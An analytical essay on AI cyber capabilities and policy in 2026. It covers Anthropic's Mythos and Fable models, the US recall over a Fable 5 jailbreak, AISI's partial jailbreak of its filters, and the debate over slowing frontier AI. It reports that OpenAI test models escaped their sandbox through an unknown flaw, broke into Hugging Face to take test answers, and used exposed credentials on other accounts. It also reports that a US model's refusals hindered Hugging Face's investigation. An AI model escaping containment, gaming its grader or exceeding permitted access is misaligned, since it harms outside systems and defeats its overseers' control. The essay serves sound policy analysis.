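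Rivals caught up quickly. GPT-5.5 had matched AISI's first Mythos result on the corporate network by May. In September the open model GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits in Anthropic's tests. By December two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run. Anthropic had predicted this, although sceptics can say that Mythos was never as special as the company suggested. Logan Graham, who led Anthropic's testing for Glasswing, expected Mythos to look "quite dumb" within a year.

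The restricted release thus gave defenders about five months before an open model had comparable skill at exploits. They found flaws much faster than they fixed them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger by the security company VulnCheck. The review counted 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. Glasswing partners may have fixed other flaws in their own products without recording them in the ledger, but on this evidence defenders left most of the head start unused.

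Recorded security flaws kept rising across the industry. By mid-November the total for 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the figure for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck credited AI with most of the increase and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, the number of exploited flaws also more than doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. If AI had mostly been finding obscure flaws that attackers ignore, the share should have fallen.

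On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper, but used no new methods. It judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

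That is close to what AISI's April results suggested, with AI doing most damage where defences are weak. Large institutions were also hit. The hackers who broke into several South Korean banks that autumn reportedly used a tool running on a DeepSeek model. But the NCSC's account supports the defensive half of the June order more than it supports the order's review of new models. Patching and properly monitoring a network makes it harder to break into whichever model attackers use, while a voluntary review in Washington does not reach a Chinese open model they have already downloaded.

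## The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them on 9 June, nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. The government treated a reported weakness in Fable 5 as a threat to national security. Anthropic, which had raised the alarm in April, replied that the danger was small.

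### One model, two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, to Project Glasswing partners, and offered Fable 5 to the general public with extra filters. One filter monitors the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI system, which helps decide whether to block the request. If the filters block a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

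The filters greatly limit what a user can do. In the models' system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), with some of the browser's defences removed. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of attempts. Because Fable 5 hands such requests to Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion depends on the filters working, because someone who got past them completely would have a tool about ten times as likely as Opus 4.8 to produce a working exploit on this test.

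Outsiders had tried to break the filters before the launch. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 with a similar set of filters. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and only two narrow ones worked, both on simpler tasks. The UK's AISI got further, testing Fable 5 itself. Within a few hours, its testers had the model answering offensive cyber questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. They were still working on this when Anthropic released the model.

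### From launch to recall

The day after the launch, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft. He thought disclosure laws such as SB 53 had been right while the risks were uncertain, but "now the risks are clearly here". Qualified third parties would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His main evidence was Mythos Preview, which he thought proved "beyond doubt" that AI models had become strategically important tools.

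Two days later the government reversed a release without any such law. At 1:15 pm on 12 June, officials telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to have a licence to provide either model abroad or to any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

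Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, had raised the alarm after its researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software flaws. But Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. A jailbreak shows what a user can get a model to do but doesn't identify the user. The jailbreak of Fable 5 also can't explain the ban on Mythos 5, because Anthropic had already lifted that model's cyber safeguards for its partners.

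The legal basis was also uncertain. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Others doubted that it applied, because customers use AI models remotely and the export regulations do not cover remote access.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials were relying on limits on who could use it rather than on the filters. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic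 broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The reported conditions do not specify how well the filters must work.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic made its case on the evening of the order in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and added test results on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The argument has four premises, and some are better supported than others.

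The jailbreak was narrow. Anthropic said it consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic accurately stated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, though AISI had made progress towards one, as Anthropic had disclosed at the launch. But the company overstated its case when it added that nobody had shown it even a concerning narrow jailbreak "that led to a harmful result". AISI's testers had sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps in a row, which most people would find concerning.

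On 12 June Anthropic described a demonstration that had turned up a few simple, minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June it disclosed that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of its ability to write exploits, so the 12 June account should have mentioned the code. Anthropic had already reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, so either that report lacked the exploit code or Anthropic left it out of its account.

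*Other public models could do the same.* This is the best-supported premise. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also found that all eight models it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Several officials told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how Alex Stamos reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk that other public models didn't pose.

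This argument is about marginal risk, with other AI models as the baseline. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes that baseline, but it is the right one for a recall, because withdrawing one model does not hinder attackers who can get the same help from another.

The comparison can't show how well Amazon's technique would work on harder flaws. Someone who gets Fable 5 to find easy flaws might make the same request about more difficult code, where weaker models would fail. Ruling this out would require testing the technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, and neither of Anthropic's statements describes such a test. The government has published no evidence that the technique worked on anything difficult.

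If one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers could not release any frontier model or keep one on the market, because every developer's safeguards have such jailbreaks. This argument is sound if the government used that standard, but officials never stated one. They may have wanted stricter treatment only for models with Mythos-class underlying abilities, and very few models would have met that description in June 2026. To argue against such a rule, Anthropic would have to defend its filters' overall record, including AISI's results.

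Anthropic's later explanation of the filters helps its case more than the claim about halting the industry does. The company had set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It argued that Amazon's technique had unlocked only requests within this safety margin. If that is right, the number of jailbreaks is a poor measure of danger, because a more cautious developer blocks more harmless requests and so leaves more of them for testers to unlock.

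Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that it would interrupt ordinary coding more often. Such interruptions can hurt defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had to investigate with a Chinese model because a US model's refusals got in the way, according to a letter from five senators to the administration, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). Anthropic reports that the later Claude Fable 5.1 allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. This is close to what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

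### What the company had said before

Many people found the defence hard to reconcile with the warnings about Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) had already noted at the launch that in less than three months Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. The statements are easier to compare when it is clear what each one is about.

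| Date in 2026 | Statement by Anthropic or Amodei | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | AI can beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws | The bare model (Mythos Preview) |
| 9 June | Without safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5's abilities to cause serious damage | The bare model |
| 9 June | Fable 5 gives no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8 | The model with safeguards |
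| 10 June | Mythos Preview proves that AI is now a tool of strategic consequence | The bare model |
| 12 June | Fable 5's risks are comparable to those of models already in use | The model with safeguards |
| 12 June | The flaws were minor, and other public models can find them | A single finding |

The warnings about the unfiltered model and the reassurances about the filtered one can all be true if the filters are good enough. Anthropic had worked on the filters since April and doubled the staff assigned to them in the month before the launch. Critics who quote the April warning against the June defence therefore need evidence that the filters fail on dangerous requests. AISI's partial jailbreak provides some evidence of this, but Amazon's finding provides very little. Amazon's finding doesn't help Anthropic much either, because a minor result from one technique does not show that the filters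 would withstand other techniques.

Amodei's essay referred to the cyber risks "that Mythos-class models present" but did not distinguish models that had safeguards from those that didn't. It appeared one day after the public got access to a Mythos-class model. An official who read it that week could reasonably have taken it as a warning about Fable 5.

Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei for the recall. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes him as complaining of "ridiculous fear mongering" and saying, "One reaps what one sows." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute wrote that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington", but that the order was still a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI. LeCun may well be right about why officials were so ready to act, but that doesn't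 show whether Amazon had found something dangerous. Even if Anthropic exaggerated in April, it could still be correct about the one jailbreak in June.

### The government's own tests

The New York Times reported that Commerce's review and testing of Fable 5 had found no significant concerns. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the launch. National Security Agency officials reportedly had no part in the decision to ban the models, despite the agency's central role in the 2 June order. Anthropic reports that Commerce's researchers at CAISI tested the old and new filters and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

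Most of this account comes from unnamed people or from Anthropic, and CAISI's opinion is public only in Anthropic's words. A test that finds no problems before release also doesn't rule out a jailbreak that someone finds later. New evidence can justify a new decision, but the new evidence here was a report that the government's own specialists could have checked before officials ordered a worldwide ban. Officials issued the order about four hours after the first telephone call.

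The ban also made better evidence harder to get because it covered AISI's British testers, who had come closest to a universal jailbreak. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that restricting foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments need in a crisis.

### Was the order political?

There are good reasons to suspect that it was. The administration had been fighting Anthropic in court since March. The day after the order, Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though it could do what Amazon had demonstrated. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, and Stamos told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for them.

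Other facts fit this explanation less well. The complaint came from Amazon, which had money at stake in Anthropic's success. Some officials had been looking for a way out of the feud, and the White House was pursuing a classified contract between Anthropic and the National Security Agency. The controls lasted only 18 days. Even David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of recklessness on 13 June, warned later that month against restricting access to America's best models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

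Officials may also have escalated because they thought Anthropic was refusing to cooperate. Sacks claimed that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak and that "Dario refused". A person briefed on Amodei's conversations disputed this and said the company had been happy to discuss the concerns. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The last two accounts could both be true, since Anthropic could have been willing to discuss the concerns but not to withdraw the model within 90 minutes.

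Hostility between the White House and Anthropic probably made the order quicker and harsher than it would otherwise have been. It explains less well why officials acted at all, because two weeks later they also restricted Anthropic's main rival.

### The restriction of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced its newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but gave only about 20 customers access. OpenAI said it had limited the preview at the government's request and had shared the participants' names with officials. According to the Associated Press, the administration had to approve each customer. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after the administration agreed.

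OpenAI said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks. In its own assessment, the company concluded that the model did not cross its risk threshold and did not call for a ban. OpenAI acknowledged that Sol might pose unforeseen risks, especially when combined with other tools, and cited that uncertainty and the model's greater abilities as reasons for a phased release. It also objected to government control of access, writing that this should not become "the long-term default".

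OpenAI got a request before release, while Anthropic got an order after release, with penalties attached. This difference mattered less in practice than it might seem, because a company that has just seen the government shut down a rival's model will find a request hard to decline. The evidence differed more, since officials had a jailbreak report about Fable 5, whereas the public accounts of GPT-5.6 mention only its abilities and the need for more evaluation. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, complained that appointees were deciding company by company, without law, process or oversight.

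### How much evidence is enough?

Members of Congress from both parties asked what standard the government had applied. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the Office of Representative Liccardo, contains the full text of a letter of 18 June in which four representatives asked for the "evidentiary thresholds" behind the order. They also asked whether other public models had the same abilities, whether the department had judged them all alike, and what facts supported the fear of foreign military use. On 3 August, the five senators were still asking for criteria that distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a weakness the developer can fix, and both from an ability that creates unacceptable risk.

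Anthropic agreed that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". In July it published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a zero whatever its other scores, though reviewers can raise the final level if they think the scale doesn't account for something.

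Amazon's finding would probably have scored zero, based on Anthropic's evidence. A company that designs a scale after a dispute can be expected to score well on it, though Amazon's involvement offers some reassurance. The scale's main merit is that it forces everyone to make the comparison with other models, which officials apparently failed to do before acting. But the score depends on the date of the comparison. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that exposed it in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today. A dangerous ability's score can therefore fall to zero simply because several companies have released it.

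The scale also doesn't specify what a government may do at each level. The law Amodei proposes in his essay would settle who tests a model and who can block it, but the essay doesn't define an "unacceptable" risk, so officials would still have had to decide whether AISI's partial jailbreak was enough to keep Fable 5 off the market. Anthropic released the model after seeing that result, but a cautious regulator could have blocked it.

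Under a workable standard, officials would need more evidence for more severe restrictions. A credible report from a company like Amazon could justify an immediate check by CAISI, and perhaps a pause of a few days if the developer could not explain the result. A worldwide ban on a product that Anthropic says has hundreds of millions of users should require proof that the jailbreak gives attackers something they cannot get elsewhere, and that a new filter would not solve the problem. In June, a new filter did much to end the dispute, and officials could have asked for one while Fable 5 stayed online.

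## The call to slow AI in autumn 2026 and the charge of self-interest

On 21 July 2026, three weeks after Fable 5 came back online, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, checks whether AI agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the filters that normally block risky hacking. The models worked in an isolated environment, where they could install software only through an internal program. OpenAI (2026) reported that they found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, so they broke in and took them.

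One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on public sale that month with its safeguards on. Another was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and has since deactivated. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and published an account five days before OpenAI identified its models as the cause. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models had gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and could have changed its private source code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets. OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed login details to get into four accounts on other services.

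### What a real break-in adds to test scores

Unlike the ranges on which AISI tested Mythos Preview, Hugging Face's network was real and had a security team. OpenAI concluded that the abilities AISI had measured "do apply in real-world settings". The security team eventually defeated the attack, so the incident is evidence about defences as well as attacks.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test what a model can do when asked, and nobody had asked these models to attack Hugging Face. The break-in is therefore also evidence of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. But the conditions were unusual because OpenAI had prompted the models to look for advanced attacks, so the incident is weak evidence of how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves for ordinary customers. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by late September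 Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into outsiders' systems, and that those also began in test environments.

A break-in is a poor basis for estimating how often such incidents happen. A test has a known number of attempts, but OpenAI's disclosure omits the number of runs in which the models stayed within their permitted limits. However, outsiders could check this account better than most developers' reports, because Hugging Face had its own logs and OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research.

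People drew very different policy conclusions from the incident. OpenAI invited security teams to apply for access to its models. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called for "broad access to AI for every defender". Willison (2026), a software developer, thought the incident was the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was making software harder to secure. Delangue and Willison had a point, since Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model to investigate. Amodei concluded that the whole industry should slow down.

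### From one incident to a slower industry

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. His other reason was the break-in at Hugging Face.

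Amodei began with an incident in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He accepted that the economic damage was minimal and that no one was hurt, but argued that a more capable swarm, if equally misaligned, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He concluded that companies had to slow down so that safety work could keep up.

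The records of the incident support the observation but not the figure of 6 to 12 months. For the forecast to come true, hacking ability must keep growing quickly, which AISI's results give good reason to expect. But misalignment must also stay about as bad while several companies are trying to fix it, someone must run a large swarm without adequate containment, and defenders across the internet must fail where Hugging Face's succeeded. Amodei gave no probability and wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of the attack, so the absence of such an attack in 2027 would not refute him, just as the absence of a biological attack did not refute his 2023 forecast. Testers could check the part about ability by measuring whether a swarm can spread across many separately defended networks and stay there once defenders start removing it.

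Even a 5% chance of $200 billion in damage would mean an expected loss of $10 billion. That would easily justify better containment, but perhaps not slowing the whole industry. The break-in most directly supports the case for containment, and OpenAI tightened its controls immediately, at what it called "the cost of research velocity".

To argue for slower development as well as containment, Amodei must also assume that safety researchers would make good use of the time. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to misbehave in instructive ways. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That is plausible, but it depends on how productive safety research would be, and the incident provides hardly any evidence about that.

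### What Amodei asked for and what the companies signed

In September Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to this. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government support because some of these agreements are legally difficult. He also proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to slow down and promised evaluators the same access.

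On 29 September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino, it commits companies to four layers of oversight. The companies themselves are to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and ensure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team is to check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator is to assess them, and an independent committee of the board is to oversee everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to discuss safety standards.

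None of the four layers limits the pace of development, and the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", and David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

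- Companies would assess the risks of each frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*.
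- An agency would block models that passed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

States could go further than the federal law, and complying with it would not protect a company from being sued. Anthropic also took steps on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones, and has put off training its next model from November until at least January. It moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

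Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day. They proposed shared limits on AI's capabilities and revealed that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September. Parekh notes in a second newsletter that they did not say who would enforce the limits, though OpenAI had asked Congress that autumn for compulsory tests.

### The charge of self-interest

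When an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, economists call it regulatory capture. Anthropic's critics often accuse it of wanting rules that its rivals would find harder to meet. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because everyone would have to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote in the conservative National Review that he was asking the government to impose "his own proposed regulations" on all frontier companies. (OpenAI has drafted rules for its industry too. Khan (2026) describes the blueprint for a federal framework that it published in June.)

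The cost of compliance is partly fixed, so it takes up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If testing and auditing cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 4% of its revenue on them, and one with revenue of $100 billion would spend 0.02%. Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier. That would exempt most start-ups, but not the challengers that most threaten Anthropic.

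A limit on pace could also protect the leader by stopping others from overtaking, and Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Whether the leader would keep its position depends on the design of the limit. If every company had to cut its research computing by the same share, the leader would probably stay ahead. With a capability threshold, the most advanced company reaches the limit first, and others can catch up while it waits. Amodei suggested both ideas in September and preferred thresholds in November, and that preference fits the theory of capture less well. Still, a threshold that lets companies with better safeguards continue would favour Anthropic if its safeguards are as good as it believes.

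Mistral, a French developer of open models, whose weights it publishes, objected to a safety report that it thought penalised this approach. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the company as calling "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" a risk in itself.

Other critics regard the talk of danger as advertising, as many did when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In an article on the AI Now Institute's website, Heidy Khlaaf accused Anthropic of using a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Amodei is open about benefiting from his company's reputation. He wrote in November that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. A reputation for safety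 would attract staff and investors whether or not it was deserved, so critics have to show that Anthropic's is undeserved.

The financial evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% on the morning of the November essay, so investors evidently did not mind the delay in training, but one morning's trading in a volatile stock proves little. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weak evidence of either sincerity or marketing, because companies must disclose serious risks to investors, and their lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of.

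The accusation that companies offer voluntary oversight to avoid binding law has a longer history. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who agreed in 1953 to keep asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk up future catastrophes to make documented harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small and to make it seem that only the companies can control the technology. In September 2023, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the industry's warning about existential risk and praised voluntary American rules. He writes that a few months later she pushed to water down much of the EU's AI Act.

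That sequence is suggestive, but it does not show that the warnings caused the change, and Kayser-Bril cites no document showing that the companies planned it. His case is stronger against the executives, including Elon Musk, who called for a moratorium in March 2023 but did not observe it themselves. His theory fits companies that offer voluntary rules better than it fits a company that asks for a law that would let officials stop it from training a model.

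Karpf has more specific objections to embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, he writes, and an evaluator at the next desk earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. He expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop a huge accounting fraud.

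This is a strong objection to the September commitment and to the accord, since a company that invites its evaluators can also send them away. A law requiring evaluators, which Amodei asked for in November, would solve the problem of authority but not that of pay. Karpf went too far in writing that Amodei wanted the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had called for binding rules in June, and in his September essay he asked governments to make other companies match Anthropic's commitment. In November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

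Politicians can use a company's offer in ways the company didn't intend, so a voluntary agreement can delay a law even if some of its signers want one. After signing the accord, Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

### The attack from the side of more caution

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories write that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

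*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the Center's three supporting charges: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it has lobbied to weaken safety bills. The February change is a matter of record. Events in California give the lobbying charge some support. Anthropic got SB 1047 amended there before cautiously favouring it, though it later backed SB 53.

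The signatories disagree about AI. They include Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligent AI likely to kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Legislators should discount Anthropic's warnings and perhaps regulate less if the warnings are exaggerated, but should regulate more if they are correct and Anthropic is ignoring them. The statement attacks the company's conduct in terms that both sides can accept, so the number of signatures does not show which policy the signatories would support.

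People inside the companies have made similar complaints. A few days before Amodei's September essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic. He said Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, Fortune (2026) reported.

Amodei answers with a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company shows that responsible practices are possible and gives others a reason to adopt them. He admits to "a real tension", because a leading company has more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this is a bad trade-off if Anthropic's own standards are, as he believes, "woefully inadequate". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* had described another problem, in which looser commitments speed up development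 and faster development gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further.

### Why a motive does not settle the matter

Anthropic has lost sales or access because of some of its warnings and limits. It kept Mythos Preview off the general market, and its dispute with the Pentagon got it excluded from military systems. Karpf points out that it did not make the larger sacrifice of delaying its public listing. The listing raised more than $81 billion. OpenAI postponed its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", though Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

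Outside bodies have also confirmed some of the abilities and events that the companies reported. AISI found that Mythos Preview was better at long attacks than earlier models, and Hugging Face knew about the break-in from its own systems before OpenAI named its models. Nobody could yet have confirmed the forecast of an internet-wide botnet.

A commercial motive makes a company's word less informative without making it false. Bayes' theorem expresses this as a ratio:

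odds of danger after the warning = odds before × P(warning if there is danger) ÷ P(warning if there is none)

If a company would issue the warning 90% of the time whether or not there was any danger, the warning should change nobody's mind. If it would do so 90% of the time when there was danger and 30% of the time when there was none, the warning triples the odds of danger. A critic who proves that a company profits from a warning weakens the warning as evidence, but doesn't weaken the evidence from Hugging Face's logs or AISI's test results.

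### Telling a sincere warning from a strategy

The best evidence against the charge of self-interest would be support for rules that bind the company itself more than its competitors. Anthropic does fairly well by this standard. It has asked for an agency that could halt its own training runs, for states to be free to pass stricter laws, and for continued liability in court. Few companies would ask for these if they only wanted to burden their rivals. But Anthropic would already satisfy some of the proposed rules, and its own wait is 14 days, while it wants everyone to wait at least 60. A reasonable excuse for the difference is that a company that waits alone loses ground to those that don't, but the same excuse would justify almost any retreat.

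Another test is whether a company keeps a promise once doing so hurts its interests. Anthropic held to its limits on military use to its considerable disadvantage, but it gave up its promise to pause before ever having to act on it. Because Amodei calls the November steps experiments, Anthropic can end them without breaking its word, so they are weaker evidence than a fixed-term commitment would be. Mowshowitz judges that the company sometimes does the right thing against its near-term interests and sometimes does not.

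Internal documents would be better evidence of motive than public essays. If a company privately dismissed the dangers it was describing to legislators, that would be strong evidence that its warnings were strategic. If its executives took the warnings seriously but continued anyway, they would be sincere and possibly reckless. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That suggests its staff believed in the danger and its management did not act on it. Comparable records of Anthropic's lobbying on each bill would show whether its private requests match Amodei's essays.

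On the public evidence, Anthropic seems to believe its warnings and to act on them until the commercial cost gets too high. Karpf takes much the same view, arguing that Amodei's concern is genuine but takes "a back seat to his commercial ambitions". If that is right, legislators gain little from debating Amodei's sincerity, because a sincere company under that much competitive pressure needs outside enforcement nearly as much as a cynical one. They do, however, have a reason not to let Anthropic write the rules. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and a bill stricter than Anthropic's or OpenAI's own proposals would be a harder test for both companies than any they have set themselves.

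## Can one developer call its models weak and dangerous?

A developer can believe each of its warnings and still contradict itself. Many people suspect Anthropic of this when they compare its statements from 2026. In February it told the Pentagon that its models were too unreliable to control weapons. In April it called one of them too good at hacking for public release. In June, after the government had restricted two newer models, Anthropic argued that the public one was no riskier than models already in use. OpenAI similarly rated ChatGPT agent "High" for biological capability while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence of that capability.

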